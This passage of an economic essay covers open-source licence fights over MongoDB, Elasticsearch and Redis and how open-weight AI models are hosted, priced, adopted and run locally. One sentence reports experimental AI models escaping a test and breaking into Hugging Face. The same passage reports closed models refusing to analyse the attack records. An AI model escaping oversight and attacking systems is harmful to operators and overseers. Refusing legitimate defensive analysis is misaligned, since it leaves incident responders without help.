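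Amazon's imitation exposed a weakness in MongoDB's strategy. A licence can restrict the use of a company's code, but another company can write different code that responds to the same commands. The court in the Windows case had thought it virtually impossible to imitate the operating system's thousands of interfaces. MongoDB had far fewer, and Amazon could afford the engineers to imitate them. Customers who moved to Amazon's DocumentDB gave up a program they could run anywhere for a closed service that ran only on Amazon's cloud.

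An open substitute with large sponsors took another six years to appear. In 2024 Microsoft began writing additions to PostgreSQL, an open-source database, so that it would work with programs written for MongoDB. Microsoft released the project under a permissive licence in January 2025 and also named it DocumentDB. That August it gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Linux Foundation (2025) listed Amazon and Google among the project's supporters, and Amazon took a seat on the steering committee, according to Techzine's *AWS pledges allegiance to interoperable open databases*.

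Microsoft also sells the software as a managed service. Microsoft (2025) put its compatibility with MongoDB at 99.03% and suggested that customers try the open-source version on their own machines first. The remaining 1% could include a function that a firm relies on. But if the software works for a firm, the firm can move its database to another cloud or run it itself, which neither Atlas nor Amazon's closed version allows.

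MongoDB has kept growing despite this. Its revenue was about $65 million in the quarter when it changed its licence and $781.7 million in the quarter it reported in December 2026, up 24% in a year. Atlas grew by 29% (Wheatley, 2026, *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate*). The SSPL may have helped by keeping other companies from hosting the original program, but it can't explain all the growth, because Atlas was already growing several-fold each year before the change.

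### Elastic's complaint and Amazon's fork

Elasticsearch is a program for searching large amounts of text, such as a shop's product listings or server logs. Shay Banon built it on Lucene, a free search library, and founded Elastic to develop and sell it. Elasticsearch's core had a permissive licence, so Amazon needed no agreement with Elastic when it began selling Amazon Elasticsearch Service in 2015.

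Tech Monitor reported an estimate that Amazon earned $100 million in 2018 from its 100 largest Elasticsearch customers alone. Elastic's total revenue in the financial year to April 2019 was about $272 million. Part of Amazon's $100 million covered the cost of machines, so Elastic could not have kept all of it even if it had won all those customers.

An example shows why Elastic found it hard to compete with Amazon on price. Suppose a developer hosts its database for 10,000 customers and spends $30 million a year on programmers, or $3,000 per customer. It also rents machines from Amazon for $6,000 per customer, so it must charge $9,000 to break even. Amazon pays only $4,000 for the same machines and nothing for the software. If Amazon charges $8,000, it makes $4,000 per customer, while the developer would lose $1,000 per customer at that price.

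Banon announced on 14 January 2021 that Elastic would drop the permissive licence. In a passage quoted by Data Center Knowledge, he wrote that Amazon's practice diverted money "that would have been reinvested into the product". From version 7.11, users of the source code could choose between the SSPL and the Elastic License, which forbids offering the software as a managed service. Elastic's ready-made copies came only under the Elastic License, according to LWN's *Banon* (2021).

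Elastic's dispute with Amazon was about more than money. In Elastic's *Amazon*, Banon accused Amazon of misusing the Elasticsearch trademark, and recalled that its chief technology officer had announced the service in 2015 as a collaboration with Elastic, which it wasn't. He also believed that Amazon's distribution of Elasticsearch contained code that a third party had copied from Elastic's commercial features. He said Elastic had found ways to work with Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. The open licence had never permitted misuse of the trademark, and Elastic was already suing Amazon over it. The companies settled that case in February 2022.

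AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* gave Amazon's response a week after the announcement. It listed nine changes Amazon had submitted to Elasticsearch and said the company had made more than 230 contributions to Lucene in 2020. Nine changes is not many for a service of that size. The Lucene work is better evidence that Amazon contributed, because Elasticsearch depends on Lucene, but it did not help pay Elastic's programmers.

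AWS had a stronger case about the licence. In 2018, when Elastic mixed some proprietary code into its published source, it promised not to change the licence of the open part, adding "and we never will". It changed that licence less than three years later. The Open Source Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* objected on behalf of outside contributors, who had donated work to what they thought was a public commons and now found it inside a proprietary product. The Initiative's board accepted that Elastic could choose any licence for its future work, but said it could not keep calling the product open.

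*Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (Mitchell, 2021), a lawyer's response to that statement, said the Open Source Initiative's criticism of Elastic failed. On the other side, a critic interviewed by Data Center Knowledge described a "rights ratchet business model", in which a company uses open source to build a market and makes the product proprietary once it has enough customers. That fairly describes what users experienced, but it seems unfair as an account of Elastic's motives, since the company had kept its core open for years while Amazon competed with it.

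Elastic could not withdraw the old licence from code it had already released, so Amazon copied version 7.10, the last open version, and launched the fork as OpenSearch in April 2021. Amazon renamed its service and promised that customers would not have to change their programs. Elastic said it would have preferred to collaborate but welcomed the new name, which ended the confusion.

Amazon controlled OpenSearch until September 2024, when it handed the project to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. In the first year, more than 400 organisations made over 8,800 contributions, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary with Community Growth*. The technical steering committee had 15 members, including representatives of AWS, IBM, SAP, Salesforce and Uber. These figures don't show how much of the work Amazon's employees still do, and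 as with Chromium, one company can do most of the work on a project that has many contributors.

Techzine's *OpenSearch doubles downloads as open source alternative to Elasticsearch* reported that downloads had risen from 700 million at the handover to 1.4 billion, and in 2026 the OpenSearch Software Foundation put the total above 2 billion. There are far fewer users than downloads if, as may happen, automated systems download the same program many times a day. Still, OpenSearch is clearly no longer just one company's response to a licence change.

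In August 2024 Elastic added the Affero GPL as a third licence option for its source code, so that it could call Elasticsearch open source again. Banon wrote that Elastic had changed the licence in 2021 knowing that a fork "with a different name and a different trajectory" would follow (Elastic). Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source organisation OpenUK, welcomed the return to open source in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*.

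Despite the fork, Elastic's revenue grew from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to $1.48 billion in the year to April 2025. Demand for search rose throughout that period, so there were enough customers for both Elastic and the fork.

### Redis and Valkey

Redis holds data in a computer's memory, where a program can reach it much faster than on a disk. A website might use it to remember who is logged in. Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer, released it in 2009 under the permissive BSD licence. The company now called Redis began in 2011 by hosting free software that others had written, and it hired Sanfilippo in 2015.

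The company behind Redis restricted the licences of some add-ons in 2018 but said Redis itself would always remain under BSD. On 20 March 2024, it announced that versions from 7.4 onwards would be licensed under either the SSPL or its own licence, which bars competing managed services. Like MongoDB and Elastic before it, the company argued that the largest cloud companies profited from its investment without paying for it. Microsoft reached an agreement with the company and continued to sell Redis.

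The complaint was weaker in Redis's case because outsiders had done much of the work. In the two years before the license change, employees of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, wrote about a quarter of the changes to the code, while Redis's own employees wrote about a fifth. Amazon and Alibaba also supplied maintainers, who review and approve changes.

On 28 March, eight days after the announcement, the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a fork of the last BSD-licensed version of Redis. Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed it, and several former Redis maintainers moved to it. Kyle Davis, who co-wrote Amazon's 2021 reply to Elastic, later became an advocate for Valkey.

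Valkey was easier to adopt than a typical new database because it kept Redis's commands. Many firms use Redis only for temporary copies of data stored elsewhere, so they can start with an empty Valkey server and let it fill up. Amazon and Google began selling Valkey as a managed service within months. In October 2024 Amazon priced Valkey 20% below Redis on machines that customers size themselves, and 33% below on the version that adjusts its size automatically. The discount is the clearest sign in these disputes that a fork lowered prices for customers. It also helped Amazon, which wanted to move customers off Redis, whose new versions it could no longer use freely.

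Redis added the Affero GPL with version 8 on 1 May 2025, after Sanfilippo had returned to the company and argued for an open licence. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, wrote that the 2024 licence change had achieved its aim, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt relations with Redis's community.

The return did not reunite the projects, partly because of their licences. Redis can include Valkey's permissively licensed code, but Valkey can't include Redis's Affero code without taking on copyleft conditions that its sponsors avoided by forking. OpenSearch and Elasticsearch have the same problem. As the versions diverge, a firm that uses the newest features of one will find it harder to switch to the other.

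### Who could afford a fork

The forks did protect users from one supplier's change of terms. Customers of Elasticsearch and Redis could keep using nearly the same software under the old licence, with new features and security fixes, and nobody needed the original company's permission. A firm that depends on a closed database doesn't have this option when the owner changes its terms.

The usual weaknesses of forks, as Nyman and Lindman described them, hardly applied to OpenSearch and Valkey. Both lost the original names, but Amazon could bring them thousands of customers from its existing managed versions and engineers who already knew the code.

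In the example above, suppose the developer closes its licence and Amazon has to hire its own programmers for $20 million a year. With 10,000 customers, Amazon's cost per customer rises from $4,000 to $6,000, so it still makes a profit at a price of $8,000. A small host with 500 customers would have to spend $40,000 per customer on the same programmers. It can survive the licence change only if a larger company pays for a fork and shares it. Because OpenSearch is open source, companies such as Logz.io, which AWS quoted in support of the fork, were able to build on it too.

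MongoDB is the exception among the three cases because its users had no comparable fork to move to, even though they had the same legal right to fork the code. Its versions from before October 2018 stayed under the Affero GPL, so any company could have forked them. But no large company took up the project, and Amazon, the obvious sponsor, had nearly finished its own closed-source imitation.

Forks don't always need backing from the largest firms. When HashiCorp restricted Terraform's licence in 2023, several much smaller companies created OpenTofu, which has survived. But customers can run Terraform themselves, so those companies did not need data centres to offer a useful substitute.

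PostgreSQL has avoided these disputes. All the large clouds sell it, and companies make closed products from it, but no single company owns the project or can change the terms for everyone. Foundations now oversee OpenSearch and Valkey, which should make another sudden change of licence much less likely. Users might have been safer if foundations had overseen the original programs from the start, though Elastic and MongoDB might then have struggled to raise the money to develop them.

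The OpenSearch fork made Amazon less dependent on a supplier many times smaller, but these cases don't show that a fork could protect customers from Amazon. If Amazon doubled the price of its OpenSearch service, customers could download the same program that day, but they would still have to move their data, rebuild their permissions and find someone to run it.

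## Open-weight models sold through hosted services

A firm unhappy with a managed database can install the same program on an ordinary server, but the largest open-weight AI models need specialised chips that few firms own. Most businesses that want to use one of these models therefore use it as a managed service run by another company, much as they did with Elasticsearch and Redis.

### What a downloaded model gives its holder

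A language model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that its developer adjusted during training. To answer a request, a computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the weights to choose a likely next token and repeats this until the answer is complete. This process is called inference, and hosts usually charge for it per million tokens.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running the model after its developer raises prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), leading closed models refused to analyse records of the attack because their safety rules treated the work as hacking.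 Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't provide much of what customers pay for in a hosted service. Taboga lists the software that calls the model repeatedly and handles its failures, the tools the model can use, a way to search for current information, the machines to run it on, and promises about security and reliability. Much of the quality of a coding agent such as Claude Code comes from the software around the model. Hospitals and banks also want a supplier they can hold to a contract, which they don't get by downloading a file from Hugging Face.

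The weights also do not enable their holder to make the next version. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included a full account of the training data. A holder can fine-tune an ageing model, but a better one generally requires a new training run. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, though some analysts doubt its figures.

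Even running a large model is expensive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the weights need 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An accelerator, a chip designed for this kind of work, might have 200 gigabytes, so a firm would need seven to hold the weights and at least one more to handle requests. At $3 an hour each, eight accelerators cost about $17,300 a month, whether or not anyone is using them.

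Suppose a host charges $3 per million tokens for the same model. The firm would have to use almost 5.8 billion tokens a month before renting its own accelerators became cheaper, and including engineers' pay would raise that figure. A firm that uses 500 million tokens a month would pay the host $1,500. The host can charge so little because it fills its accelerators with requests from many customers.

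Developers report the same difficulties. In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, open models made it into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of the respondents, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle, 24% named maintenance, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate these obstacles.

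### Who hosts the models

Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and Together run open-weight models for customers, according to a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) also lists Groq, Cerebras and FriendliAI. These companies compete with the hosting services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

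Publishing a model's weights lets other companies sell access to it. In late 2025, OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many hosts, offered the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts, but the closed model GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Five hosts offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak, at −0.23.

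Leaving a host is also easy, and takes very little work compared with the 3,500 hours in the cloud migration example. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that a buyer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of text. A customer who changes hosts but keeps the same model doesn't have to rewrite its prompts.

On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla called the first such increase for an open model. DeepSeek's customers can look for another host with the same weights, whereas OpenAI's customers would have to pay a similar increase on a closed model or change models. Other hosts may not be much cheaper, though, if a chip shortage caused the increase.

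Hosting can also let customers use a Chinese model without putting their data under Chinese control. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted similar restrictions that July. An Australian firm that worries about Chinese data laws can use DeepSeek's weights on an Australian host's machines without sending its requests to China. The firm still has to check the model for censorship or hidden faults, because these come with the weights.

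### How markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If open weights threatened the large AI companies, those companies' shares should have fallen when a strong open model appeared. Taboga compared the releases of two open models that were close to the best closed models of their day. DeepSeek released R1, which reasons step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026.

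DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview. Moonshot charged more for K3, at $3 and $15, which was about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used more tokens than Sol to reach an answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less. K3 was also half as fast as Sol.

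Taboga measured each price change from the close on the first day of a short period to the close on the last. He used market commentary to choose the periods, because investors reacted to R1 only after several days but to K3 at once.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
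| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies fell most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 seemed to show that good AI needed fewer chips, which hurt Nvidia, the main chip supplier, while K3 only added another model supplier at the existing price. That was worst for companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which also sold open-weight models and little else.

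Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares in general, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga didn't try to separate these influences and doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls. He also had no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, which weakens the comparison between the two episodes because they might have fallen then too.

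The differences among Chinese companies within the July period are more informative. Alibaba and Tencent also publish open-weight models but lost almost nothing, and both have large businesses that could gain from cheaper AI. Contracts tracking the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%, but these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders can move the price.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also found that investors distinguish open from closed releases, though it looked at government debt. It covered more events, with 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term American bond yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of a closed model and rose by about as much around an open one. Björkegren could not establish why. Investors may have different expectations about who will profit, or the two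 kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July, within days of the launch, as reported in Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). The company said that requests had brought its machines close to their limit (TechNode, 2026). The pause applied to consumers, and Moonshot reserved its computing capacity for existing subscribers.

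Taboga takes this as proof that a model without enough machines is an incomplete product. But at launch Moonshot had scheduled but not yet released K3's weights, so other companies could not yet serve the customers it turned away. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any host with spare accelerators can run the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as a way to turn other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. It is particularly useful to Chinese developers, which have trouble buying the best chips, although the hosts keep much of the money customers pay.

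### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue, even though open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

Accounts of the study give inconsistent figures for how much more closed models cost. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, says six times as much, but then gives average prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a ratio of eight. Taboga repeats both figures. The ratios come from two averages in the original paper, both of which give more weight to heavily used models. Over the whole study period, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, or about a sixth, while the dollar prices are averages for the summer of 2025. "Six to eight times" is therefore a fair summary.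 Eastwood's statement that closed models cost "87% more" is a slip, because open models cost 87% less.

Some customers were paying more for a model that did worse on tests. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and programming at less than a tenth of the price, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70% if everyone in this position switched to a better and cheaper open model. The same percentage drop across a worldwide market of $35.1 billion would save $24.8 billion a year.

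This figure overstates the waste. It leaves out the cost of switching, assumes that test scores capture everything customers want from a model, and treats OpenRouter, with under 1% of the market, as typical of the rest. If open models had not existed, their users would have had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, and total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Open models therefore saved customers little in 2025, unless they also held down the price of closed ones. Nagle and Yue think they probably did, but could not measure the effect.

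A year later the traffic looked very different. Taboga estimated the share that went to closed models from the four leading American labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Four US labs' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

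Nearly all the decline came in the last six months. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Yet the four labs' traffic had grown almost fortyfold since January 2025. Open models seem to have gained most of the new traffic without taking much of what the labs already had, just as newcomers to the cloud market grew while Amazon's sales were still rising.

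Token counts exaggerate the change because they weigh cheap and expensive tokens equally. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025, the four labs would still receive about 70% of the money with 23% of the tokens, even if every other model were open. Agents, which are programs that work through long tasks on their own, now generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). An agent that repeatedly rereads the same files overnight can use more tokens than an office full of people, and its owner has good reason to pick a cheap model.

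OpenRouter's customers are also probably readier than most to try an open model, because they chose a service designed for switching between models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered using OpenRouter's data and decided against it, partly because it overrepresents models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere. A large bank that uses Claude or GPT will usually have a contract with the developer or a cloud company, so its traffic won't appear in the data.

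### The claim that three companies have 88%

The World Economic Forum article says that three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs. It recommends open weights as a remedy and advises governments to invest in domestic open-weight models. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and could benefit from such investment.

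The figure comes from Tully and colleagues, who put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. In November 2025 they asked 495 AI decision-makers at American companies what share of their work went to each model. They weighted the answers by the size of each customer and checked the results against published accounts. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, the company its report ranks first, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

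The report calls the 88% a share of "usage", but according to its notes, the figures approximate spending. Shares of usage and spending differ widely when one kind of model costs several times as much as another. In Menlo's 2026 survey, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but they accounted for only 4% of spending.

Prices explain the gap. Open models cost American companies an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. For every 100 million tokens, a typical mixture would therefore be

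19 × $0.13 + 81 × $0.70 = $2.47 + $56.70 = $59.17

and $2.47 is about 4% of the total.

Spending has become more concentrated since the 88% estimate. In 2026 Anthropic had 55% of it, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, a combined 95%. The three companies' contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose from 2,770 to 4,067, more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Open models nearly doubled their share of use in the same year.

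Other data on American businesses also show few leaving the large labs. Ramp, a business payments company, reported in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 were customers of platforms that offer open and Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported a rise to 6.1% in July. Of the June group, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical business.

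It makes sense that the heaviest users switch first, because they recover the cost of switching soonest. At Menlo's average prices, a firm that uses 10 billion tokens a month would save $5,700 a month by switching to an open model. If rewriting its prompts and testing the results took 700 hours at $100 an hour, the firm would need about a year to recover the cost. A firm that used a trillion tokens a month would save $570,000 a month and recover the same cost in about four days. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

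Customers who stay with the large labs could still benefit if the labs cut prices to keep them. Ramp had seen no broad price cuts by the summer of 2026, and took this as a sign that the labs weren't losing much business. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study compared different models, and the expensive ones may be popular because they are better, but the finding gives a lab little reason to expect that a price cut would bring in many new customers.

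### How far open models lag behind

Customers may be willing to pay more because the best models are still closed. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model could complete.

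Open models are further behind in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

A four-month lag matters little to a firm that summarises customers' emails, since last spring's best model could already do that, but it does matter to a software company whose rivals have a better coding agent today. By the time an open model catches up, the closed labs have usually released a newer model. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than K3, a few days after K3's launch. Open weights can therefore put pressure on the price of older abilities while the closed labs keep charging more for new ones.

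Open-weight developers may also depend on the closed labs to keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on such data.

Taboga doubts that distillation is enough for long tasks. A model that copies another's successful answers doesn't see how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a probability ε of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in T steps is

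1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If the chance of a mistake at each step (ε) is 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in a ten-step task and 63% in a hundred-step task. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and open developers also train their models by trial and error, which teaches the models to recover from mistakes. Still, if distillation explains part of open developers' progress, closed labs could slow it by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding more of their models' reasoning.

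### Concentration among open models

Open models could replace dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic with dependence on one or two other developers. Longpre and colleagues examined this possibility using records of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to exclude old models that automated systems keep downloading.

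Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads. Their share then fell sharply as thousands of volunteers adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image-generation model, and developers outside the top 20 came to account for more than half. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen received 14% of recent downloads, and China's share passed that of the United States, 17.1% to 15.8%.

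Downloads are a poor measure of hosted use. A student who downloads a model to try it once counts the same as Fireworks, which might download it once and serve it to thousands of companies. Most downloads are also of small models, which many people run on their own machines. The median in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and K3 has about 7,000 times as many.

Spending is more concentrated. In Menlo's 2026 survey, Kimi took 61% of what American companies spent on open models, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Qwen 3%. These shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,125, slightly higher than the figure for the three large labs' shares of the whole market. A year earlier, Llama was the most popular open model among these companies, and Chinese models made up only about a tenth of their open-model use.

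A customer who dislikes Moonshot's terms may be able to get K3 from another company, so Moonshot may have less power to set terms than an index that high would normally suggest. Some of the money that American companies spend on Chinese open models goes to American hosts, although the headline of the Chinese report says that these companies pay 89% of their open-model bill to Chinese AI. The report itself mentions Cursor, an American coding company that built on a Chinese open model and used Fireworks to run it during training.

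Switching hosts doesn't give customers a say in the next model. Only 10% of AI developers in Menlo's survey trained models further for their own purposes, and 91% of those relied on outside partners to do it. Most users run a model as released and wait for its developer, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, to improve it.

Many hosts in turn rent their accelerators from larger companies, so a customer who moves from one small host to another may still be paying Amazon indirectly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive 61% of cloud spending, but that figure is only a rough guide to who owns AI computing, since it includes ordinary servers and leaves out the chips that companies such as Google and Meta keep for their own models.

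Further down the supply chain, Nvidia sells most of the accelerators. Taboga puts Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April 2026 at $82 billion, up from $44 billion a year earlier, so cheaper models have not hurt its sales. Demand for chips grew because people used so many more tokens. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek R1 came out had expected customers to need fewer chips.

### Why large companies release weights

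Nvidia also publishes open-weight models, called Nemotron, and releases the training data for some of them. Spolsky's argument about complements explains its motive, since every company that runs a free model needs chips, and Nvidia sells them.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Axios points out that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, so such a model can be useful without matching the best closed ones. Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because customers need machines to run it, and Amazon rents them out. Having its own model also makes Amazon less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, although it has invested in both.

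OpenAI and Google sell access to their models, so they have to be careful about which weights they release. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are small enough to run on modest hardware, and neither company publishes the weights of its best models. Releasing a small model can win over developers and take customers from Chinese rivals without giving away the main product. In July 2026, most American AI labs signed an open letter in favour of open weights, including some that keep their best models closed.

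Meta has changed course twice on open models. Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of them in 2024, but a year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released, citing new safety risks. Those concerns may have been sincere, but Meta was also spending heavily on AI by then and had more to lose by giving the results to competitors.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and no other major version that year. Tully and colleagues partly blamed this for the fall in open models' share of the American enterprise market from 19% to 11%. Firms that had built products on Llama could keep using the old weights, which no one could take away. For a better model, they had to switch to another developer's or wait for Meta, which released new open-weight models in August 2026.

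## Open-weight models run on people's own machines

People who want to use downloaded weights without paying a host need a program that runs the model on their own machines. The open-source program llama.cpp does this on anything from a laptop to a cluster of servers. *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) lists Ollama, LM Studio and Jan among the tools built on llama.cpp.

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023, soon after the first Llama came out. Meta's own code for running Llama required Nvidia hardware, and Gerganov wanted the model to run on a MacBook. He warned users that he had written the program in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that he ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama on a laptop that night and a version almost twice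 as large the next morning.

### How a model fits on a laptop

A model produces one token at a time, and the processor has to read the weights from memory again for each one. On a home computer, this reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of llama.cpp. A smaller file helps because it fits in less memory and the processor can read it faster.

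Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and there are eight bits in a byte. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs

7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 14 billion bytes, or 14 gigabytes

A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold only the 4-bit version. A laptop with enough memory for either version that reads 70 gigabytes a second could produce at most 5 tokens a second at 16 bits and 20 at 4 bits.

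Quantisation means storing weights in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and 4 bits only 16, so the program has to round the weights, which it does in small groups. For one group of 32 weights, it might choose a step of 0.1 and record each weight as a whole number of steps between −8 and 7. A weight of 0.3142 becomes 3, which the program later reads as 0.3. The program must also store each group's step size. If that takes 16 bits per group, it adds half a bit per weight, and the file grows from 3.5 to about 3.9 gigabytes.

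Rounding a model's weights changes its answers, usually only a little at 4 bits per weight and much more below that. The llama.cpp documentation lists formats from 1.5 to 8 bits. It also describes how to split a model between a graphics card and a computer's ordinary memory when the model is too large for the card.

### What a household, a firm or a data centre can run

A household can easily run a small model. Brethof AI's *llama.cpp server and web UI review* tested one with 9 billion parameters on a PC with an RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card made for games. A single command downloaded the model and opened a chat page, without requiring an account. Answers came in about a second, and the model took 15 seconds to read a 36-page document. The official llama.cpp site suggests small models for beginners, including some from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI.

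Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. It would need 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits and 1,400 at 4 bits, but the actual file takes 1,560 because Moonshot stores some of the weights at 16 bits. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, offers smaller files in its guide *Kimi K3*. The table compares them with files for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion parameters, whose sizes come from Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*. The last column is a rough judgement.

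| Model and format | Size of weights | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | Most households |
| 7 billion parameters, 16 bits | 14 GB | A household with a good PC |
| Kimi K2.6, about 2 bits | 350 GB | A firm with one large server |
| Kimi K2.6, full quality | 610 GB | A firm with one large server |
| Kimi K3, "1-bit" | 594 GB | A firm with one large server |
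| Kimi K3, "2-bit" | 861 GB | A firm with one very large server |
| Kimi K3, full quality | 1,560 GB | A data centre |

The "1-bit" file averages about 1.7 bits per weight, because Unsloth uses more bits for the weights where rounding does the most damage. Its most likely next token matches the full model's 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the "2-bit" file. A different token can be just as good, but a firm that buys a server for K3 and runs the 1-bit file gets a noticeably different model from the full one.

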